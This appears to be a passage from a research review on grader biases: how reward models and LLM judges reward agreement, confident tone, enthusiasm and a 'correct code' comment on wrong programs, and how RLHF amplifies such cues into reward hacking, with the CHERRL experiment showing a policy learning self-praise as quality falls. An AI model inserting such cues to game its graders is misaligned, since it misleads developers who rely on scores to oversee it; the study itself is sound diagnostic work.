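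| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

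Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards agreement is weak overall and often appears where agreement is appropriate. Preferring answers that confirm a valid factual claim, for example, means preferring correct answers. The figure for Arena's users and invalid moral claims, which seems a serious exception, may partly reflect a preference for tactful corrections over blunt ones, because the scale gives a soft challenge a higher score than a strong one. Participants in the Reddit experiment had the same preference. In a stricter yes-or-no analysis, Arena's preferred answers were only slightly more likely to agree when they should not have.

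Reward models show a clearer preference for agreement. *One Bias After Another* added a suggested answer to the user's question and counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models still preferred it 24% to 63% of the time. The older DeBERTa model preferred wrong suggestions 63% of the time and right ones 60%, so it hardly mattered whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that if most of the claims in a preference dataset are valid, people may reward agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn that agreement itself earns a reward.

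### Code that comes with a claim of correctness

A model can also praise its own work, and code makes it possible to check whether the praise is deserved. *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, from the 2026 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), uses programs that people wrote for a beginners' coding contest. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), it has 200 problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each. The researchers removed all comments and then made one of six changes, none of which affects what the program does:

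- Self-declared correctness: a comment that reads "correct code".
- Authority: a comment saying that an expert wrote the program.
- Reverse authority: a comment saying that a beginner wrote it.
- Misleading task: comments that misdescribe what the program does.
- Variable renaming: random strings of 24 letters as variable names.
- Illusory complexity: an extra function that the program never uses.

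LLM judges reasoned step by step and then decided whether each program was correct. The table gives the results for self-declared correctness in Python, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted, no comment | Correct programs accepted, with comment | Wrong programs accepted, no comment | Wrong programs accepted, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 92% | 37% | 49% |
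| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 88% | 37% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 83% | 19% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 83% | 17% | 42% |

The two-word comment made every judge more lenient towards both correct and wrong programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had been too strict, so accuracy rose from 72% to 74% for Claude and from 66% to 71% for Llama. The comment gave them no information about the code, and anyone measuring only accuracy would have mistaken the bias for an improvement.

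Claims about the author mattered less. A comment saying an expert wrote the code had small and inconsistent effects, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards acceptance in most cases. A comment saying a beginner wrote it lowered acceptance nearly everywhere, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 64% to 53%. This fits workplace research on supplication, the tactic of advertising one's weaknesses. The misleading comments did more damage than either, with an average change of 15.3 points, but they confuse the grader and are not self-praise.

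Illusory complexity, such as unused functions in a program, is closer to displayed effort. Adding one unused function changed graders' accuracy by 3.1 points on average, in no consistent direction. When eight were added, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 37%. The additions also made the programs several times as long, so the result may be a length bias. Long, meaningless variable names usually raised acceptance too, even though they make code harder for people to read.

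The researchers also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging each program. The "correct code" comment then raised its acceptance of wrong programs from 30% to 37%, compared with the original increase of 12 points, but its accuracy on programs without any comment fell from 72% to 67%.

Even a description of an answer's tone can influence a judge. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) attached the note "Communicates in a confident, constructive tone" to one of two solutions. On a hard problem, the note raised the probability the judge gave the correct solution from 0.012 to 0.707. On an easy problem, a note on the wrong solution lowered the probability of the correct one from 0.977 to 0.594, which did not change the verdict. These results cover only two problems, but they show that an irrelevant sentence can have a large effect.

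### Hedged and confident answers

Confidence is harder to assess than self-praise because a hedge can be useful information. A grader who knows the answer should rank a direct correct answer first, a hedged correct answer second, a hedged wrong answer third, because the hedge warns the reader, and a direct wrong answer last. *One Bias After Another* uses this ranking as its standard and compares the wordings "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

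All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, they often chose a direct wrong answer instead, which lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Some preference for directness is reasonable when the answer is correct, but it shouldn't be strong enough to make a grader choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

The researchers then added the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers to test whether reward models favoured high confidence on the questions they could answer and low confidence on the others. The correlation was 0.35 for the best reward model and practically zero for DeBERTa. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models score an otherwise identical response higher when it includes a higher numerical confidence.

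LLM judges appear to penalize hedging too. Lee and colleagues (2025) found a penalty for markers of uncertainty, according to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026). *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples from job interviews graded by LLMs. In one, Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The paper attributes the score to the tentative "I try to", but the judge complained about a lack of detail, and the answer is rather general. Examples like this can't show how much the hedge affected the score.

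*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested, which put them at high risk of accepting wrong ones. Relying on an answer is different from giving it a high grade, but users who believe a wrong answer have little reason to mark it down.

### Why the findings differ

In contrast, Faros AI's test of persuasive code comments found no measurable effect, and the people in the Reddit experiment preferred replies with softer claims. The table compares the main results on confident wording and self-praise. It includes *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which made one of two candidate answers more assertive and compared three ways of prompting the judge.

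| Grader | Task | Change in wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reward models (*One Bias After Another*) | Questions with a definite answer | A hedge before the correct answer | Accuracy 22.6% lower |
| Four LLM judges (*Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*) | Verdicts on short Python programs | A comment reading "correct code" | Wrong programs accepted 12 to 25 points more often |
| Faros AI's judge | Failed patches scored against a checklist | A comment calling the patch correct and complete | +0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
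| LLM judges (*Faithful or Fabricated?*) | Choice between two candidates | More assertive phrasing | Verdicts shifted by 0 to 2, 4 to 11 or 8 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| People (Isley and colleagues) | Moral advice | Softer claims and more acknowledgement | +1.50 points out of 7 for human replies, +0.13 for model replies |

Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict. When a question has a definite answer, a hedge suggests that the answer may be wrong, so a grader who can't check has some reason to rely on it. In moral advice, reasonable people may disagree, and "I may be missing something" is partly a courtesy. The receptive rewrites also changed several things at once, so people may have liked the acknowledgement and only tolerated the hedging.

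The kind of verdict a judge is asked to give probably matters too. The EACL judges had to decide whether a program was correct, and a comment reading "correct code" answers that question directly. Faros AI's judge had to check a list of specific requirements, and a general claim of correctness doesn't satisfy any of them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* supports this explanation, because changing only the prompt made the difference between almost no effect and a shift of up to 14 points.

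The judges differ too. No judge in the EACL benchmark is newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the two Llama models were the most easily swayed by self-declared correctness. Newer judges may discount such claims. Lukassen and colleagues found that naming a famous model as the author of the worse answer biased GPT-3.5 Turbo but none of their 2026 LLM judges. They did not test claims of correctness, so it is unknown whether the claim "correct code" would still sway a current judge.

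Researchers also use "confidence" for different kinds of wording. In one test item from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the wrong answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. The benchmark labels the correct answer as hedged, but it is a plain statement that nothing in particular happens. That item compares emphatic wording with plain wording, while *One Bias After Another* compares plain wording with doubt. A grader who marks down "I'm not entirely sure" won't necessarily reward "indisputable", and might even find it suspicious. To separate the effects of doubt and emphasis, researchers would have to give the same graders doubtful, plain and emphatic versions of both correct and wrong answers.

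## How one good impression raises scores on other criteria

Many graders score several criteria at once, such as accuracy, completeness and tone. A halo effect occurs when an enthusiastic manner raises the other scores as well as the score for tone. A developer then can't see all the credit given for enthusiasm in the tone score, or control it just by changing the weight on tone. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and enthusiasm adds 10 points to the tone score, which raises the average by 2 points. If it also adds 3 points to each of the other four scores, the average rises by 4.4 points, and more than half of that gain comes from criteria unrelated to tone.

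### Real and illusory halo

Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. Army officers had rated their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and Thorndike thought the correlations between these ratings were "too high and too even". In three officers' ratings, physique had an average correlation of .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Physique is unlikely to be that closely related to these qualities, or about equally related to all three. Thorndike concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

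High correlations between scores don't by themselves prove that one good impression raised the others, because good qualities often go together. William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, separated true halo, the real correlation between qualities, from the illusory halo that raters add. Raters add more of it when they have seen little of the person's work or when the categories are vague. True halo can also occur in model outputs. A model that understands a question will usually answer it more accurately and explain the answer more clearly, so a grader who gives high marks for both may be right.

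### Measuring halo in what is left over

To separate the two, researchers can work out what score each grader should have given and examine the deviations. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for LLM judges that mark essays. The judges' raw scores on different criteria correlated at .48 to .79, and those of trained human raters at .54 to .74, but these figures mostly reflect real differences between good and bad writers. Sunkavalli removed those differences with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

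log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a judge gives a score in category k. θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity and δ the criterion's difficulty. Each judge scored every essay several times, so ρ allows for differences between rounds, and τ(k) is the difficulty of moving up to category k from the one below.

The fitted model gives an expected score for every combination of judge, essay and criterion. Sunkavalli takes the difference between the actual and expected scores, called the residual, and divides it by the spread the model predicts. Residual halo is the correlation between a judge's residuals on two criteria, averaged over all pairs of criteria.

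Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give two essays 120 points each for grammar and 120 each for argument. The judge instead gives one essay 160 on each criterion and the other 80 on each. The judge's severity and the essays' quality can't explain the difference, because the predicted scores already account for them. The judge seems to have liked one essay and disliked the other, and to have scored both criteria accordingly.

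The model estimates an essay's quality from all the graders' scores together, so a cue that impresses every grader counts as quality. Residual halo therefore captures only the impressions that graders don't share. If every grader gave extra marks for looking thorough, this method would miss most of the effect. Finding it would require a test that varies the cue itself, such as a matched pair.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

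Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before data collection began. It covers 12 LLM judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 are English essays from the public ASAP collection.

The judges differed widely in severity. On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it and 133 points below its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human ones at between .47 and .56, so the judges would have seemed nearly interchangeable from the correlations alone.

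Judges whose scores correlate similarly with human scores can also differ in halo. Across ENEM's five criteria, the judges' residual halo averaged .264 and ranged from .15 to .49. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the two lowest, although their correlations with human scores were almost the same (.50 and .51).

It is less clear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. In the planned comparison, the judges' average halo exceeded that of trained human raters by slightly more than the margin set in advance. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays on one rubric, and the raters had marked two sets of English ASAP essays on another. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges mark the same English essays on the same criteria as the raters, and they showed less halo than the raters.

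| Comparison | Residual halo of LLM judges | Residual halo of trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: judges on ENEM essays, people on ASAP essays | .15 to .49, mean .264 | .00 to .07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
| Same essays and criteria, ASAP set 7 | .07 to .36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Same essays and criteria, ASAP set 8 | .27 to .58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

On each set, at least one of the two human raters showed as much halo as any judge, or more. Sunkavalli treats this check as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved, partly because the check was added after the planned result was known.

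Another reason for caution is that the check may favour the LLM judges. When 11 of them were added to the two human raters, the humans' halo rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59, although their scores had not changed. This is probably because of how the statistical model estimates quality. With only the two humans, each one's opinion made up half of the estimate, which left little to appear as a personal impression. Once the LLM judges were included, they largely determined the estimate, so any human opinion that differed from theirs looked like halo. The safest conclusion is that LLM judges show halo, to widely varying degrees, and that nobody has established whether they show more of it than trained people do.

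### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

In the main audit, each judge returned all five ENEM scores in one short reply. An LLM writes its reply from left to right, so earlier scores can influence later ones. Asking about each criterion in a separate call prevents this.

Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate call on 125 essays. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was small and exploratory, and part of the drop may come from noise. Random variation in a single reply can push all five scores in the same direction. Separate replies vary independently, so the scores correlate less even if the judge's impressions are just as strong.

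About half of the halo remained. A judge that rereads the whole essay for each criterion can form the same impression each time. Separate calls stop one score from influencing another, but the judge still sees an enthusiastic tone when it is supposed to be checking facts. Averaging repeated scores removes random variation, but not an impression the judge forms at every reading.

Less halo should make the individual scores more accurate, but two larger comparisons found no general gain in accuracy from separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite Thorndike and Cooper among their reasons for scoring criteria separately by default. In September 2026 they ran three LLM judges both ways on nine sets of material, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, and compared the verdicts with human labels. That makes 27 comparisons:

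- In 16, the two methods were within five percentage points of each other, allowing for uncertainty.
- In 7, the data could not settle the matter.
- In 4, the methods differed significantly, with whole-rubric scoring ahead in two and separate scoring ahead in the other two.

Both clear wins for whole-rubric scoring came on essays by English learners, the material most like Sunkavalli's. With the whole rubric, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human level 5.9 percentage points more often, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 6.1 points more often. Some of this improvement may come from less severe marking. Luna marked the essays 1.28 levels too low on average when it scored each criterion separately, and 1.05 levels too low with the whole rubric. Its accuracy rose on vocabulary, syntax and phraseology but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Scoring separately also cost 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and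 1.2 times as much for the third judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had 12 LLM judges compare pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They measured agreement with human annotators by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights the three possible verdicts (one answer, the other or a tie) equally. Judging each criterion in a separate call lowered average agreement by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts and by 3.0 points when they also wrote reasons. The reasons were twice as long in separate calls. Annotators declared a tie on truthfulness in 72% of cases, far more often than the judges did, so a judge that has to write at length about truthfulness alone may be finding differences where people see none.

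None of this contradicts Sunkavalli's result, because neither comparison measured halo. Agreement with people is also a poor test for halo, since people's scores contain it too. In HelpSteer 2, one of the collections that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human ratings of correctness correlate at .94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. In PRIMEAPE, one annotator judged each pair on all five criteria, and favored different answers on different criteria in only 10% of pairs. If such labels partly record a general impression, a judge with less halo may match them less well. To test whether separate calls make a judge more accurate, researchers would need criteria with independent answers, such as a fact-check for accuracy and a count of missing items for completeness.

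PRIMEAPE also suggests that some criteria are more susceptible to bias than others. On average, the judges chose the longer answer more often than people did, by 6.5 percentage points for naturalness and 1.4 for relevance. They also favored answers from related models more on overall quality and naturalness than on safety. The longer answers differed in content too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of length, but they fit Cooper's view that vague categories leave more room for a general impression.

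### Misreading an answer or valuing the cue

An enthusiastic answer can win for two quite different reasons. A grader may misread it, and believe that it is more accurate because it sounds keen. Or the grader may judge its accuracy correctly, notice the enthusiasm and simply like it. Halo is a case of misreading. If enthusiasm affects only perceived accuracy and the grader's liking for enthusiasm itself, its total effect on the overall score is:

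effect = w(enthusiasm) + w(accuracy) × s

Each w is the weight the grader gives a quality, and s is how much enthusiasm raises the grader's perception of accuracy. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for enthusiasm and 1 for accuracy, and s is 0.3. Enthusiasm then adds a total of 0.5 to an answer's score on the Bradley-Terry scale, enough to win 62% of comparisons with an equally good answer that lacks it. If a developer sets the weight on enthusiasm to zero, the enthusiastic answer still wins 57% of comparisons, because the grader still overestimates its accuracy.

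In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what judges perceive from what they value. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 LLM judges choose the better answer in each pair. In separate calls, every judge also said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and enthusiasm. The judges did this twice, once with the answers in each order, which took 182.7 million calls.

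Judges often agreed about the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. In one pair about home workouts, 8 judges preferred the first answer and 11 preferred the second. All 19 thought the second was more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion thought the first was more insightful. Across the collection, judges who chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges who chose the same winner.

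The 85.9% figure excludes two small judges that were strongly biased towards one position, and it counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same reading in both orders. When the judges had chosen different winners, 22% of the possible comparisons met that condition. With a single reading of each attribute and no consistency requirement, the judges agreed on 76.5% of attributes and 76.7% of winners, so the extra agreement on attributes disappeared. Judges therefore agree about the differences they perceive reliably, but there are many they don't perceive reliably.

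Judges may also agree because they all misread an answer in the same way, so agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with each other considerably more than they did with people. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same on all seven of their sets with graded levels.

### What the weights show about enthusiasm and effort

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute, using a logistic regression like the one behind a simple reward model. Each judge's weights were stable (split-half reliability of .91 to .99), but they differed between judges (average correlation of .61). They still differed when the regression predicted every judge's choices from the same majority reading of the attributes. In that analysis, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to the correctness of the final answer, and Mistral Small 24B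 gave its largest positive weight to formatting.

Another comparison supports this. When two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and disagreed on none, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, though noise and unmeasured qualities may explain some of these cases. When they disagreed on at least one attribute, the figure was 21.8%, so differences in perception also matter.

The table shows the results for attributes that bear on effort and enthusiasm, with two measures of correctness for comparison.

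| Attribute | Agreement between judges who chose the same winner | Agreement between judges who chose different winners | Size of weight in judges' choices (average attribute = 1) | Match with reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 3.94 | 78.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 1.15 | 73.7% |
| Enthusiasm | 91.3% | 90.0% | 0.45 | 63.0% |
| Assertiveness | 86.9% | 85.0% | 0.64 | 64.9% |
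| Elaboration | 84.7% | 82.3% | 0.49 | 64.7% |
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 0.80 | 58.7% |

In the last column, the 63.0% for enthusiasm means that the more enthusiastic answer was also the one marked as preferred in the reference labels 63.0% of the time. This is only an association, and the labels come from people, AI models and benchmarks, so the figure doesn't show how much the judges valued enthusiasm. The column before it describes the judges, but it gives only the size of the weight, so a judge that penalizes enthusiasm counts as much as one that rewards it.

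By this measure, the judges gave little weight to enthusiasm, assertiveness or elaboration for their own sake. Final-answer correctness counted nearly nine times as much as enthusiasm, so misjudging correctness would also affect their choices more. If enthusiasm led a judge to favour an answer on correctness in only one case in nine, this would affect its choices about as much as enthusiasm's direct weight does. The weights don't show whether this happens, because Cao and colleagues recorded the judges' perceptions but not whether they were accurate.

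The agreement figures are consistent with misreading but don't establish it. Two judges agreed equally well about which answer was more enthusiastic whether or not they chose the same winner, but their agreement about correctness was 26 points lower when they chose different winners. They may have chosen differently because they disagreed about correctness, or liking one answer may have affected how correct they thought it was. Matched pairs could help, because added enthusiasm should raise the accuracy score if the grader misreads the answer, but only the overall verdict if the grader values the enthusiasm itself. The compar:IA voters who more often called replayed text incorrect may have misread it in this way.

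### Which remedy suits which problem

When a grader gives too much weight to the wrong attributes, changing the weights can improve its judgments. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute readings and learned new weights from three-quarters of the reference labels. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per source, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges tested, though fine-tuning on all the training data did better on three of them. For the small judge Qwen3.5-4B, reweighting only six attributes gave a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 5.7 for all 87.

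Much of the average gain came from RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65% to 94%. Without it, the average gain was 4.0 points. In the RM-Bench pairs used, the preferred answer was always plain and the rejected one more elaborate and formatted, so the new weights could succeed largely by penalizing elaboration. This shows that reweighting can remove a judge's preference for elaborate answers, but also that it copies whatever preference the labels contain. The more verbose answer matched the label 79% of the time in Nectar, which was labelled by AI, and 27% of the time in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. Fitting the weights to Nectar could easily teach a judge to overreward length.

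Reweighting is less suitable when the grader misreads the answer. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers, reweighting lowered average agreement from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi K3's from 93.5% to 80.5%. A developer could give enthusiasm a negative weight to offset the inflated accuracy scores it causes, but this would also penalise enthusiastic answers that the judge had read correctly.

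Developers can address misreading by giving the grader firmer evidence about the content, such as a reference answer or a test of the code. They can also delete praise and claims of careful checking before the answer is graded for accuracy. Scoring each criterion in a separate call is worth trying where the individual scores matter, for instance when a developer uses them to decide what a model should improve, but the grader still sees the cue.

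## How training teaches models to display these signals

A grader's bias does the most damage when its scores are used to train a model. A voter's slight preference for lists has only a small effect on a ranking, but a policy trained on that preference can end up writing lists almost every time, because training keeps making higher-scoring outputs more likely. The preference usually reaches the policy through a reward model, so it can grow once when the reward model learns it and again when the policy is trained on the reward model's scores.

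### From preference data to the reward model

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced five cues from the training data into the reward models: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. All four reward models in the study were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

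The researchers then made 100 matched pairs for each cue, using the double rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, and had three people judge each pair. The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, more of a cue correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's, so the reward models tended to favor cues that people mildly disliked.

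A small imbalance in annotators' choices, such as 54.4% for jargon, can become a consistent preference in a reward model. Annotators with that lean still choose the plainer answer 46 times in 100. A reward model that turns the lean into a small bonus adds it in every comparison, and in a matched pair little else can outweigh it. If nothing else explains the imbalances, they correspond to bonuses of 0.18 for jargon and 0.64 for structure on the Bradley-Terry scale. This explanation is less complete for vagueness, since Bharadwaj and colleagues name only structure and jargon as examples of cues that the chosen answers tended to have.

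They also tested three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Workplace research had suggested the opposite, because an LLM judge is not the person being flattered. The reward models chose the flattering version less often than people did.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer showed a given cue and had GPT-4o add the cue to the losing answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

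For the other two cues, the treatment increased disagreement, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had originally favored structure about as much as people did, and flattery less, so there was no excess preference to remove. The added pairs always put the cue in the losing answer, which teaches a reward model to penalize the cue rather than ignore it. Developers who use this method need to measure people's preferences first and add counterexamples only for cues that the reward model favors more than people do.

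### How a small bonus becomes a habit

In the next step, the policy trains against the reward model, under the penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Developers commonly aim to maximize

E[r(y)] − t × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for an output y, π₀ is the starting policy and π is the trained one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, and t is the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this expression has a known form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to explain why training can make models agree with false beliefs more often:

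π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / t) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that outputs with a cue earn a bonus b and otherwise have the same rewards as outputs without it. The constant cancels when one divides the probability of displaying the cue by the probability of not displaying it, which leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(b / t)

If a policy claims to have checked its work in 10% of its outputs, the odds of the claim appearing are 1 to 9. Suppose the claim earns a bonus of 0.5. With t = 0.25, training multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the claim appears in about 45% of outputs. With t = 0.1, training multiplies them by exp(5), or about 148, and the claim appears in about 94%. In a single comparison between equally good answers, the answer with the claim wins only 62% of the time with the same bonus.

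The table gives the result for other starting points, again with a bonus of 0.5.

| Share of outputs with the cue before training | After training, t = 0.5 | After training, t = 0.25 | After training, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

Even the small imbalance in the Skywork data could matter at this stage. With t = 0.1, a bonus of 0.18 would raise a policy's use of jargon from 10% of its outputs to 39%. The bonus of 0.64 for structure would raise its use of lists from 10% of outputs to over 98%.

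During training, as in a single comparison, a bonus of 0.5 for the cue offsets a loss of 0.5 in quality. When the bonus is large compared with the quality differences that the reward model can detect, the policy learns little besides displaying the cue.

In practice, outputs with and without a cue also differ in other ways that affect their rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that a cue becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r / t) is higher among outputs that have it. If the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing average rewards. If the penalty is weak, the few highest-scoring outputs dominate the average, so a cue can spread even if it usually lowers the reward. For example, if long answers scored worse than short ones on average but earned all the highest scores, a policy under a weak penalty would still learn to write long answers.

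Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the people who label the data, and show when their bias towards agreement makes the reward model favour agreement. In their experiments, such gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tested. They derive a penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the simple case above, the penalty that restores the original odds equals the bonus b.

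All of this describes a perfectly optimized policy. Real training runs stop before that point, and they can reinforce a cue only if the policy sometimes displays it.

### An experiment with a known bias

When a model's scores rise in ordinary training, nobody knows how much of the rise is better work. Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL to get around this. One LLM judge scores each output against a rubric from 0 to 1, and a second checks whether the output has a particular cue. The policy is trained on the sum:

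reward = clean score + 0.5 × cue

The cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The researchers record both parts separately, so they can see when reward and quality diverge. The clean judge may have its own biases, but its scores differed by only 0.095 on average from two of the researchers' scores on a sample of outputs.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They used two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. On each set they ran four experiments, rewarding particular words, a particular structure, a closing blessing or kind wish (which they call tone), or explicit praise of the answer itself.

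In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues defined the onset as the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring outputs containing the cue had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Tasks | Rewarded cue | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset of reward hacking |
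|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the cue accompanied good work before any hacking began:

odds ratio = odds of the cue in successful outputs / odds of the cue in unsuccessful outputs

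An output counted as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the cue was more common in successful outputs than in unsuccessful ones. The policy generally learned cues with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a cue often appears in successful outputs, training reinforces it along with whatever made those outputs successful, so it spreads before the bonus has much effect. A cue that mostly appears in unsuccessful outputs has to overcome their low clean scores.

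Six runs is a small sample, and the two lowest odds ratios are for self-praise, which may be slow to spread for some other reason. Cues that are more common at the start should also spread sooner, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a cue is. Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs without hacking, which rewarded tone on VerInstruct and structure on HealthBench, to rarity. Kind wishes are unusual in answers to formatting exercises, and rigid structure is unusual in medical advice, so the policy may not have produced enough examples to learn from. Longer training might have changed the result.

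Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start sooner, at step 70 instead of 133 for words on HealthBench and at step 262 instead of 316 for structure on VerInstruct. Once hacking had begun, most cues spread quickly, but structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. Qwen3-4B also had trouble producing structure on request, succeeding 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other cues.

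To measure the damage, the researchers tested the trained policies on a separate benchmark of instruction following, IFBench, and on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench score after VerInstruct training | HealthBench score after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for structure | 27.3 | No hacking |
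| Bonus for tone | No hacking | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

With the self-praise bonus, the policy ended up scoring well below its starting point on both benchmarks. Self-praise took the longest to learn and did the most harm, perhaps because it interferes with the task. For example, a sentence congratulating the answer can break an instruction about length or format, which would also explain why self-praise was rare in good outputs.

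On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge, the VerInstruct policy trained on self-praise scored 10.5, while the one trained on clean scores alone scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge rewards some of the habits that hacking produces. The evidence is mixed, because the self-praising HealthBench policy scored 8.5 on the same benchmark and its clean counterpart scored 10.6. If the judge does reward these habits, a developer who checked progress with a similar judge could mistake the hacked policy for the better one.

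CHERRL did not test length, written-out reasoning or claims of careful checking. These signs of effort often accompany good work, because a policy that works through a problem will usually write more than one that guesses. If the pattern in the odds ratios holds, a policy should learn to display them early, while its answers are still improving. Developers would then see length, reward and quality rise together and have no obvious reason to worry. The harm would come later, when extra length still earns reward but no longer improves quality. Empty boasts are easier to catch because they tend to appear late in training and make the answers visibly worse.

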